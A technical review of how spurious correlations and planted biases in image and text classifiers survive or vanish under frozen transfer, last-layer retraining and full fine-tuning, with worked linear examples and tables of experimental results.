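| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The new heads raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 points, to about the level of group DRO. Average accuracy fell, as one would expect, since the average gives most weight to the groups where the shortcut works.

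Another experiment was closer to ordinary frozen transfer because the classes changed. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an extractor trained on ImageNet and fitted a head for nine broad categories, using photographs in which background and object are naturally correlated. This head correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random backgrounds. Fitting the head on the same frozen features, but to images with random backgrounds, significantly improved accuracy on both kinds of image.

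A new head was much less effective at changing a preference for texture over shape. An ImageNet network classified images by shape in 21.4% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. Refitting its head on images with the original texture removed raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The frozen features evidently contained some information about shape, but reweighting them could not reproduce what a retrained extractor learned.

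Izmailov and colleagues also fitted heads to predict the spurious feature, the background, instead of the bird. On features from networks trained to minimize average loss on Waterbirds, these heads reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy. The extractors therefore encoded the background about as well as the birds. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to recover. On CelebA, gender became harder to recover during training in many networks, so learning a task can weaken a spurious feature somewhat.

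The earlier finding that group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds lay mostly in its head also held more widely. Across six datasets, none of the group-robust methods improved on average-loss training by more than 1 or 2 points once both networks had new heads. The best group DRO networks already had heads that were close to optimal, so they gained nothing from a new one, except on satellite images, where the new head also adapted to more recent pictures. Frozen transfer from such a network discards its head, where most of its robustness lies.

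Results on Waterbirds overstate how much networks learn about core features from biased data, because pretrained features do nearly as well there. Pretrained features with a new head reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% for features trained on Waterbirds. CelebA and the text datasets are stronger evidence that networks can learn core features from biased data, because training on the task improved the features more.

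### The balance of the head's data

Some earlier work found that a new head improved worst-group accuracy even when its data seemed as unbalanced as the network's own training data. This should not happen in the worked example, because the same data would lead to the same weights. Hill and colleagues looked for an explanation in December 2025.

They first hypothesized that neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same features, lets majority groups dominate those features and bias the original head. The features of new images would not collapse, so a head fitted to them might find a more robust boundary with the widest possible margin. The experiments contradicted both steps. The training features did not collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the new heads were still far from the widest-margin solution after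 ten times the usual number of steps.

The balance of the groups explained the results much better. A new head brings significant gains only when its data are better balanced than the network's. When the head's data were worse balanced, it did worse than a network trained on all the data, including the part set aside for the head. At minority-to-majority ratios from 0.05 to 1, the new head's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio as the head, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

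The worked example leads to the same expectation. When the ratio of minority to majority examples is r, the spurious feature's weight is ln(1/r), which is 3.00 at r = 0.05, 1.61 at 0.2, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0 at 1. It drops below the core feature's weight of 1.10 once r exceeds one third.

On Waterbirds, the earlier gains came from training the head on the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor method of balancing the classes had weakened the original networks, which left the new heads more room to improve. Without any balancing, a new head did no better than the original network on any of the four datasets.

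However, groups of equal size are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1, because the best mixture contains more examples from the majority groups.

### When the extractor learns the core feature poorly

Balanced data can only help a new head if the extractor provides a usable core feature. *Freeze then Train* derives its condition on noise, mentioned earlier, from a model in which the label equals a core signal plus noise with variance η_c², and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance η_s². Training minimises its loss by giving the core feature the share

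α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious feature the rest. The noisier the core feature is, the less training uses it.

Suppose the extractor outputs only one number, a mixture of the two features in these proportions. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, α is 0.2. A new head can restore the core signal to full strength by multiplying the mixture by 5, but this also gives the spurious part a weight of 4. After the correlation disappears, that part is pure noise. The head's output therefore has either a weak core signal or a lot of noise, no matter how well balanced its training data are.

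*Freeze then Train* analyzes two-layer linear networks with unlimited data. It proves that if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, the error after refitting approaches at most (1 + η_c²/η_s²) times the lowest possible error. If the core feature is noisier, the paper proves a lower bound on the error that can grow in proportion to η_c²/η_s².

Experiments on Waterbirds showed the same pattern. Flipping 10% of the labels, without changing the background's correlation with the label, lowered worst-group accuracy after refitting from 95.0% to 87.6%. The groups were the two backgrounds, and the test labels were correct. Training on Waterbirds improved the ImageNet features by 1.8 points when the labels were clean, but made them 5.5 points worse when 10% were flipped.

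The proposed remedy keeps a quarter of the features fixed as summaries of the pretrained features, chosen without the labels, and trains the rest. With 10% label noise, it scored 92.4%, while the fixed summaries alone scored 93.1%. At that noise level, the benefit therefore came from preserving pretrained features rather than from the features trained on Waterbirds.

In the worked example, the core feature matches the label less often than the spurious one does, which is the unfavourable case in this theory. An extractor trained on such data with average loss might not output c as cleanly as the example assumes.

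In nonlinear networks, an easy spurious feature can also slow the learning of a harder core feature that has no noise. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this in a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of data. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the spurious feature, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

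The network provably learns the third input first and exponentially fast. It soon classifies the majority examples with confidence, so they produce almost no gradient, and the minority examples are too few for the network to learn the real rule from them. If the minority becomes rare quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if the third input were uninformative.

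When exceptions are more common, the evidence comes from simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. In that calculation, the spurious contribution settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of examples that are exceptions. This is 1.39 when λ is 20%, the same as the weight of s in the worked example. The core feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.44 when λ is 20% but only 0.09 when λ is 1%. A network can therefore learn the core feature from a small share of exceptions, but much more slowly.

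In simulations with enough exceptions, several neurons learned the real rule, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. But a separate set of neurons still encoded the spurious feature. Freezing this network's hidden layer would preserve both sets, and a head trained on biased target data could rely on either.

### Mixed features and earlier layers

A linear head can easily drop a spurious feature that has its own neurons, but this is harder when one neuron responds to both the core and the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training images, 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Le and colleagues pasted patches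 onto malignant images for validation and testing, and fitted a new head to data with equally sized groups.

| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report a gain in accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst at the start. With the new head, however, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose from 64.4% to only 77.7%, and average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

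The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons, including some that responded only to patches. Some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. Any weight on such a neuron makes the head use both the lesion and the patch, unless other neurons cancel the patch's contribution. Le and colleagues identified these neurons from maps of where in the image each neuron was active, which they acknowledge can be inaccurate.

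After refitting, accuracy was higher on both groups with patches than on either group without them. The patches on benign images were real, while those on malignant images had been pasted in. The new head's training data included 60 pasted examples, so it may have learned a new shortcut by telling the two kinds of patch apart.

Earlier layers might still separate features that the last layer has mixed together or lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected features from every layer before fitting a group-balanced head. Compared with using last-layer features alone, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on a set of skin images, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on skin images is about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the selected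 features came from the later layers, so the earlier ones added little.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided four image architectures into six blocks, with the linear head as the last. They trained two versions of each network in parallel, one on clean data and one on biased data, and exchanged blocks between them while keeping everything else about training the same. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs watermarked with a digit.

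No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The spurious feature entered in early blocks for watermarks and in late blocks for gender in CelebA. Training the extractor on biased data but the head on clean data avoided 67% to 88% of the accuracy loss caused by the bias. The remaining 12% to 33% came from damage to the extractor that training the head on clean data did not repair. These figures are for accuracy on a whole clean test set, so the damage to the worst group could be larger.

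### What freezing guarantees

Freezing the extractor prevents biased target data from changing it. Training on the target task therefore can't erase core features learned from the source task, and the source classifier can still be used with its old head. But that classifier's robustness depends on both the extractor and the head, so a classifier with a new head may not be robust.

If the extractor's output did not depend on the spurious feature, every head would be robust to it. For example, if φ gives identical features to two images that differ only in their background, no head can treat them differently. Good worst-group accuracy on the source task does not show that the output is independent of the spurious feature. A direct check is to fit a head that predicts the spurious feature from the frozen features, as Izmailov and colleagues did. If a linear head fails, that is reassuring for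 frozen transfer with another linear head, though a more complex head might still recover the feature.

An extractor that encodes the spurious feature can still be safe if its core features are good enough. Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested the reverse combination, an extractor trained on clean data with a head trained on heavily biased data. On Waterbirds, training only the head on biased data caused less than 1% of the accuracy loss caused by training the whole network on it. On CelebA, the share was between 0.1% and 17.5%, depending on the architecture. The bias was entirely on the target side, as in the worked example, but the outcome was much better than in that example.

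This is probably because these extractors had learned the same task from clean versions of the data, so their core features already separated the classes well and the head could gain little from the spurious feature. In the worked example, a core feature that was right 95% of the time would have a weight of ln 19 = 2.94, which a spurious feature that was right 80% of the time could no longer outweigh. When the target task has different labels from the source task, the core features for the target task are usually less developed, so a biased head gains more from the spurious feature.

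## Does full fine-tuning remove a spurious feature learned on the source task?

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it can remove a spurious feature that a frozen extractor would keep. Whether it does depends largely on the target data. In experiments with biased source data, fine-tuning usually corrected a model's reliance on a feature if that reliance caused errors on the target examples. If the feature never varied in the target data, much of the reliance remained.

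### Weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) explains this with a linear classifier that starts from source weights. In linear or logistic regression, each training example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input vector, so every update lies in the span of the target inputs (the set of vectors made by adding multiples of those inputs together). Fine-tuning therefore never changes the part of the source weights that is perpendicular to this span. If there are fewer target examples than input dimensions, some directions are always perpendicular to the span.

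Suppose an image has three features, and the third is 1 if the image contains a yellow square and 0 if it does not. The source weights are (0.2, 0.6, 2), so the square strongly favours the positive class. The target data consist of two images without squares:

(1, 1, 0) with label +1, and (−1, 1, 0) with label −1.

With the squared loss ½(w·x − y)², the gradient for one example is (w·x − y)x. The source weights give the two images scores of 0.8 and 0.4, so the errors are −0.2 and 1.4. The gradients are (−0.2, −0.2, 0) and (−1.4, 1.4, 0), and their sum is (−1.6, 1.2, 0). One step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (1, 0, 2).

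These weights fit both target images perfectly, so training stops. The weight on the square is still 2, because the third entry of every gradient was zero. Adding a square to the negative image raises the image's score from −1 to +1, so the prediction is wrong.

A spurious feature may not vary in the target data, as in this example. If it does vary, relying on it may increase or reduce the target loss. The table compares these three cases. In the data where relying on the square increases the loss, both images appear once with a square and once without. In the data where relying on it reduces the loss, only the positive image has a square. The scores are for the negative image with a square, so a positive score is an error.

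| Target data | Final weights, biased source | Score | Final weights, starting from zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | (1, 0, 2) | 1.00 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.00 |
| Contradicting | (1, 0, 0) | −1.00 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.00 |
| Rewarding | (0.30, −0.70, 1.40) | 0.40 | (0.83, −0.17, 0.33) | −0.67 |

All six classifiers fit their target data perfectly. The source weights make no difference when the data contradict the square, because only one set of weights fits all four images. When the data reward using the square, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent from the biased source weights ends at a set that relies heavily on the square.

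Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove the general result for logistic regression. If the target loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to

ŵ = w* + P w₀,

where w₀ is the starting point, w* depends only on the target data, and P keeps the part of w₀ that is perpendicular to every target input.

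A feature can also be present but constant in the target data. If all the target faces are women, for example, the effect of gender is indistinguishable from the intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to every score.

The argument holds exactly only for linear models. In a neural network, updates to the first layer still lie in the span of its inputs, but later layers can change how the network uses the first layer's response to a square. A penalty on large weights can also shrink a weight that receives no gradient from the data.

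### A yellow square on pictures of dogs

Salman and colleagues tested the idea on real networks by adding a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, which has 118 dog classes. They left the labels unchanged, trained a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) on the modified data and transferred it to other datasets that contained no such squares. They then measured how often adding a square turned a correct target prediction into a wrong one:

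P[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y],

where C is the classifier and T adds the square. A square might also cause errors by covering part of an object, so they compared each model with one from unmodified ImageNet.

With a frozen extractor, the planted square caused extra errors on all the target datasets tested. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Salman and colleagues also transferred several other architectures to CIFAR-10. The square still affected the frozen models, but after full fine-tuning, every other architecture seemed more robust than ResNet-18. The main experiments may therefore overstate how much of the bias survives full fine-tuning in other networks.

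The linear argument explains why some reliance on the square survives, but it does not predict how much. Marking more dog images with the square made the source model more sensitive to it, and a linear classifier would carry this greater sensitivity over to the target task unchanged. Yet the transferred networks' sensitivity showed no clear trend with the square's frequency, and marking even a small share of the images was enough for sensitivity to transfer.

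Whether further training removes a planted feature may depend more on how the network encodes it than on how often it appeared. Min, Qin and colleagues (*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, 2023) planted patterns in CIFAR-10 and then trained the networks further on clean images of the same classes. Both full fine-tuning and training a new head generally removed the influence of patterns planted in at least 10% of the source images, but not of those in 5% or fewer. Min and colleagues suggest that networks encode frequent patterns separately from ordinary features but entangle rare patterns with them, making the rare ones harder to remove.

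In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested a similar case by adding a small box to a share of CIFAR-10 images, with the box's position indicating the class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images from the same classes without boxes. When 60% of the source images had boxes, the fully fine-tuned network scored 75.7% on images without a box, 98.4% with a box in the correct position and 23.6% with a box in a random position. The network could recognise objects after fine-tuning, but a box could still override what it recognised.

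The next table gives accuracy with no box and with a randomly placed box. Full fine-tuning used the larger of two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update).

| Source images with a box | Full fine-tuning, no box | Full fine-tuning, random box | New head only, no box | New head only, random box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.7 | 23.6 | 71.6 | 36.3 |
| 70% | 75.8 | 27.7 | 70.9 | 29.9 |
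| 80% | 71.3 | 37.6 | 65.1 | 27.0 |
| 90% | 67.2 | 49.6 | 59.3 | 24.6 |

Fully fine-tuned models relied less on the box when more of the source images had contained one. A likely reason is that their source models had learned less about the objects, so the weights had to change more to fit the target data. Lubana and colleagues give this explanation for the case in which every source image had a box. The trend did not hold in every setting. With the smaller learning rate, accuracy with a random box was between 15% and 18% regardless of the share of source images with a box. On a version with 100 classes, it stayed between about 10% and 13% even with the larger rate.

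Full fine-tuning was also not always less biased than a frozen extractor. At the larger learning rate, it did better with random boxes when 80% or 90% of the source images had them, but worse at 60% and 70%. At the smaller rate, it did worse at every percentage. An even larger learning rate removed the reliance on boxes, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such large updates can destroy much of what the network gained from source training.

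### When the square appears at random

Salman and colleagues also tried target data in which the square appeared at random across the classes, so predicting from it would cause errors during training on the target task. Full fine-tuning on these data corrected the bias, but training only a new head did not fully remove it.

Retraining the head on balanced data often works, but it works less well when the same features respond to both squares and dogs. Full fine-tuning can change the extractor so that it has separate features for each.

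The corrected network may still encode the square. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning often made only small changes on top of abilities learned in the source task, and that a few more training steps could revive those abilities. The models performed artificial tasks such as counting symbols, so image classifiers might behave differently. Even so, a low error rate on images with squares shows only that the square no longer changes the current model's predictions.

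### People, gender and ImageNet's own biases

A yellow square is easy to control but unlike most natural biases. Salman and colleagues therefore trained a network to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but not with the cats. They then adapted it, with either a frozen extractor or full fine-tuning, using 485 new photographs of each animal without people. Both methods produced models that were highly sensitive to people. A comparison model whose source data contained no people was also slightly sensitive to them, perhaps because other objects tend to appear alongside people in photographs.

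A second experiment used CelebA faces to predict whether a person was young or old. The biased source data contained 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, so gender alone predicted the age label correctly 80% of the time. The comparison source had 2,500 faces in each group. Salman and colleagues then adapted both models to three target datasets of 10,000 faces, each with as many old as young people of each gender:

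| Target dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

On all three datasets, the model from the biased source was more sensitive to gender than the model from the balanced source, both with frozen extractors and with full fine-tuning. It is unsurprising that the bias persisted with the women-only data, where gender does not vary. The other two datasets include men and women of both ages, so predicting age from gender would cause errors. Even so, full fine-tuning on equal numbers of men and women left some of the bias in place.

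For their third test, Salman and colleagues used ImageNet without adding any bias. A chain-like pattern makes an ImageNet model more likely to predict "chainlink fence", and a round yellow shape makes it more likely to predict "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class. Adding either pattern to CIFAR-10 test images pushed the transferred models' predictions heavily towards particular classes, whether the extractor was frozen or fully fine-tuned. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 showed no such shift.

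The chain-like pattern and the yellow shape are useful for the source task because fences and tennis balls look like that. They become spurious only when the network uses them for CIFAR-10. A network can therefore learn features that are spurious on the target task from a source dataset that contains no misleading correlation. The comparison does not show whether pretraining on a different dataset would have caused less harm, because the only alternative tested was no pretraining.

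### Correcting the bias through the target data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pretrained one network to classify gender in CelebA and three control networks to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 images for 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the model labels as having it.

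For seven of the 11 attributes, the network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the most biased control network. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags), it was more biased. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the target data and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender.

More target data reduced the inherited bias. The difference between the gender-pretrained network and a control network disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags, although both networks could still have a gender bias learned from the target data.

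For the eyebags task, Wang and Russakovsky next raised the share of women among the people with eyebags in the 1,024 fine-tuning images, either by choosing different images or by giving some of the existing ones more weight. In the test data, this share was 20%. The table shows the results for MoCo, a network pretrained without labels. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The gap is the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

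| Women among people with eyebags | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −46 | 0.892 | −45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −27 | 0.886 | −34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −5 | 0.86 | −17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by 19 points with almost no loss of AUC. Reweighting helped less, probably because it added no new examples of women with eyebags. With only 128 fine-tuning images, the composition had to change more to produce a similar improvement.

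They found a similar pattern for chairs in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using 5,000 fine-tuning images and a network pretrained to recognise places. Raising the share of women in pictures with chairs from 20% to 40% changed the gap from −2.4 to −0.2 points and left AUC at 0.84. Results on COCO were noisier than on CelebA, and changing the composition did not always reduce the gap.

These experiments show that modest changes to the target data can greatly reduce the total bias, but they don't show how much of the original bias came from pretraining. MoCo's 46-point gap appeared after fine-tuning on data in which eyebags were four times as common among men, and a network without source bias might have learned the same association. Comparing the gender-pretrained and control networks gives better evidence about inherited bias because both were trained on the same target data.

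### Do the two studies conflict?

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their conclusion differs because Salman and colleagues froze some layers. Freezing cannot be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also found inherited bias after full fine-tuning.

The content of the target data explains more of the difference. In most of the experiments where bias survived full fine-tuning, the target data contained no evidence about the feature, because they had no squares, no people, no men or no fences, depending on the experiment. Wang and Russakovsky always included both men and women, and their corrections added people who broke the association between gender and the attribute. When Salman and colleagues similarly placed squares at random, full fine-tuning corrected the bias too.

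In Wang and Russakovsky's corrected data, women made up 40% of the people with eyebags, so gender still predicted the label slightly, yet the gap almost disappeared. Evidently, making a feature less predictive can be enough to nearly close the gap, especially if the network has another good way to predict the label.

The age experiment with equal numbers of men and women does not fit this explanation. Its target data contradicted the bias, and its 10,000 images were well above the number at which Wang and Russakovsky's networks converged. This may be because the source and target tasks were the same. The biased network could already predict age fairly well, so fitting the target data may have required only small changes to features that mixed age with gender, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's gender-pretrained network had to learn a new attribute. The learning rate may also explain the difference.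 Wang and Russakovsky searched for the one with the lowest validation loss, and Lubana and colleagues' results show how much it can matter. None of these experiments varied the task and the learning rate separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

Fine-tuning can also preserve a good property of the source model when the target data carry no information about that property. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, to recognise blond hair. They used only 64 images, all of women, and paired each original photograph with a copy edited to change the hair colour. Their model was accurate and much more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. It also worked on men, though the fine-tuning data contained none.

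Like the women-only data in the age experiment, these 64 images gave the model no information about gender. The opposite results make sense if CLIP's initial features did not strongly link gender with hair colour, whereas the source model in the age experiment had learned to link gender with age. Gender helped predict the label in CelebA, so fine-tuning on it could introduce a bias whatever features the model started with.

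A larger comparison found little sign that source bias carries over in practice. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) adapted 29 versions of CLIP to answer questions about images and write captions. Across 28 combinations of bias measures, tasks and attributes such as gender and skin tone, they found no consistent correlation between a model's bias before and after adaptation. The models' internal representations became more alike during adaptation, which could have erased differences in their original biases.

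However, their measurements of the original bias were unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on images of guitars. Such noise could hide a real relationship. Comparing existing models is also a weaker test than planting a bias in one of two otherwise identical source datasets, as Salman and colleagues did.

### When the target data reward the shortcut

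If the spurious feature also predicts the target label, fine-tuning is unlikely to remove it, and more data may not help. Wang and Russakovsky saw this in a subset of COCO where the objects in a picture strongly predicted a person's gender. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference in bias between a gender-pretrained network and a control network. On CelebA, more data had eliminated that difference.

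A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and each of its attention heads gives some patches more weight than others. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) report that one of the 144 heads in a transformer pretrained on ImageNet focused on text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays, such as a hospital code. They counted an X-ray as affected if the head gave the patches in the top-left corner more than twice as much attention, on average, as those in the centre, which was true of 123 of 200 X-rays.

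When the researchers filled in the corner with realistic tissue texture, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images but not in the others. This suggests that the text was drawing the head's attention away from the lungs.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then fine-tuned all 12 layers on 200 X-rays for 15 passes through the data. Of the 123 affected images, 121 remained affected, and the total rose to 125. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. They argue that attention to the text was useful on the target data, because the codes identify hospitals and some hospitals have more patients with a given disease. They did not measure the correlation between codes and disease, and they leave the most direct test, fine-tuning on X-rays without the text, to future work.

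The training settings are another possible explanation. The learning rate was low and fell by a further 15% with each layer closer to the input, so the head may have changed little regardless of the data. The source bias also differs from the yellow square, because pretraining on ImageNet had already produced a detector for high-contrast corners, whereas any association between hospital codes and disease would have to be learned from the X-rays.

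It is also unclear whether the head affected diagnoses. Disabling it in a separate chest X-ray classifier changed 10 of 200 predictions (5%), at almost the same rate in affected and unaffected images. Disabling two more suspicious heads changed 10% of predictions, again without a larger effect on the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. It is equally possible that the classifier made little use of the text. The attention pattern survived fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish that the model's predictions relied on the shortcut.

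*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) measured predictions directly. In the target dataset of 420 eye photographs, patients with glaucoma were older than healthy ones, so age helped predict the diagnosis. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of 24 blocks in a network pretrained on retinal images. This nearly doubled the strength of the relationship between age and the glaucoma score among healthy eyes, where a higher score for older people cannot reflect the disease. AUC did not change, so a standard accuracy check on the same dataset would have missed the stronger dependence on age.

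## Do robust source features stay robust when the target data are biased?

Even if a source model has learned features that would work for every group in the target task, fine-tuning it on biased target data can produce a classifier that fails on some groups. Fine-tuning can damage the features for inputs that the target data leave out. It can also lead the classifier to use a shortcut that works on most of the target data. Training the new head before the rest of the network greatly reduces the damage to the features but does little to keep the classifier from using the shortcut.

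### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Frozen transfer usually does worse than full fine-tuning on familiar inputs, but it can do better on unfamiliar ones. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using a two-layer linear network. The extractor is a matrix B that turns an input x into k features, and the head is a vector v, so the prediction is v·Bx. The correct output is v*·B*x, and pretraining has produced an extractor B₀ close to B*. The target inputs span only some of the input directions, while the test inputs also vary in the others.

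With the squared loss, the gradient with respect to B for one example is 2(v·Bx − y)vxᵀ. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the features unchanged in every direction perpendicular to the target inputs, by the span argument of the previous section. It changes the features in the other directions, and a single head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained extractor outputs the single feature x₁ + x₂. A head that multiplies this feature by 2 would be correct for every input. The target data contain only the input (1, 0), with label 2, and the new head's weight starts at 0.

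Frozen transfer raises the head to 2, so the network predicts correctly everywhere. Full fine-tuning raises both the head and the feature's weight on x₁. If the steps are very small, the squares of these two numbers grow by the same amount, so the difference between the squares stays at 1. Training stops when the product of the two numbers is 2, which happens when the weight on x₁ is 1.60 and the head is 1.25. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct for (1, 0) but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1).

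Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the error that holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].

L is the mean squared error on the shifted test data, w* contains the correct weights on the inputs, and ε bounds the error in the pretrained features. The number σ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ compares the input directions that the extractor uses with those missing from the target data, and its cosine is above zero if every combination of features depends at least partly on missing directions. The distance between the starting head v₀ and the correct one enters through φ:

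φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|.

The proof uses the same link between head and features as the example. The features do not change in the missing directions, so the network can only be right there if the head comes close to v*. But a head that starts far from v* cannot get close without large changes to the features of the target inputs, and the network then makes errors on those inputs. Stopping early does not help, because the bound holds throughout training.

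If ε is large, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. As the pretrained features approach perfection, frozen transfer's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. But on data like the target data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can adjust them.

### Training the head first

The distance φ is usually large because the new head starts at zero or at random values. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest training the head on the frozen extractor first, then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first stage would bring the head to 2 and the error to zero, so the second stage would have no gradient to change the features. They prove that this works in general if the pretrained features are perfect, but acknowledge that frozen transfer alone would also have no error in that case.

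They then compared the three procedures on real image networks, using six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. They chose learning rates and stopping points without looking at the shifted data.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Frozen | Head first, then full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
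| Same animal categories, different species or breeds | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL (similar objects, another source) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 (a close imitation) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Frozen transfer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original datasets closely. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted data raised fine-tuning's average only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for frozen transfer.

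The quality of the pretrained features also mattered. With a pretrained network that was about 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning reached 71% on the shifted animal photographs, while frozen transfer reached only 66%.

Measurements of the features fit the theory only loosely. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the linear model, features outside the span of the target data do not move at all. Training the head first cut both movements by more than 90%, so the head's starting point does affect how far the features move, even if the linear model leaves out much of what happens in a deep network.

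This theory also assumes that the correct weights fit the target data perfectly, so moving away from them would not lower the loss. A spurious correlation in the target data breaks that assumption. In the earlier worked example, training the head alone made the classifier follow the spurious feature, so full fine-tuning from that head would start with a classifier that already relies on it.

### Missing inputs and misleading correlations

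Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. A shift is out-of-support if the test data contain inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training data, such as night photographs for a model trained only on daytime ones. It is in-support if the test data contain the same kinds of input as the training data but in different proportions. The shift in Waterbirds is in-support because all four groups occur in the training data.

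According to the logistic regression theorem described in the previous section, the source weights affect the final predictions only for inputs outside the span of the target inputs. Pretraining should therefore help with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones.

The theorem requires the target loss to have a minimum. Logistic loss has none when a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, as large networks often can, so the argument needs experimental support.

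Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured effective robustness, which corrects for the fact that better models tend to do better on every test set. Using models trained from scratch, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the original data. Then

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted by the line.

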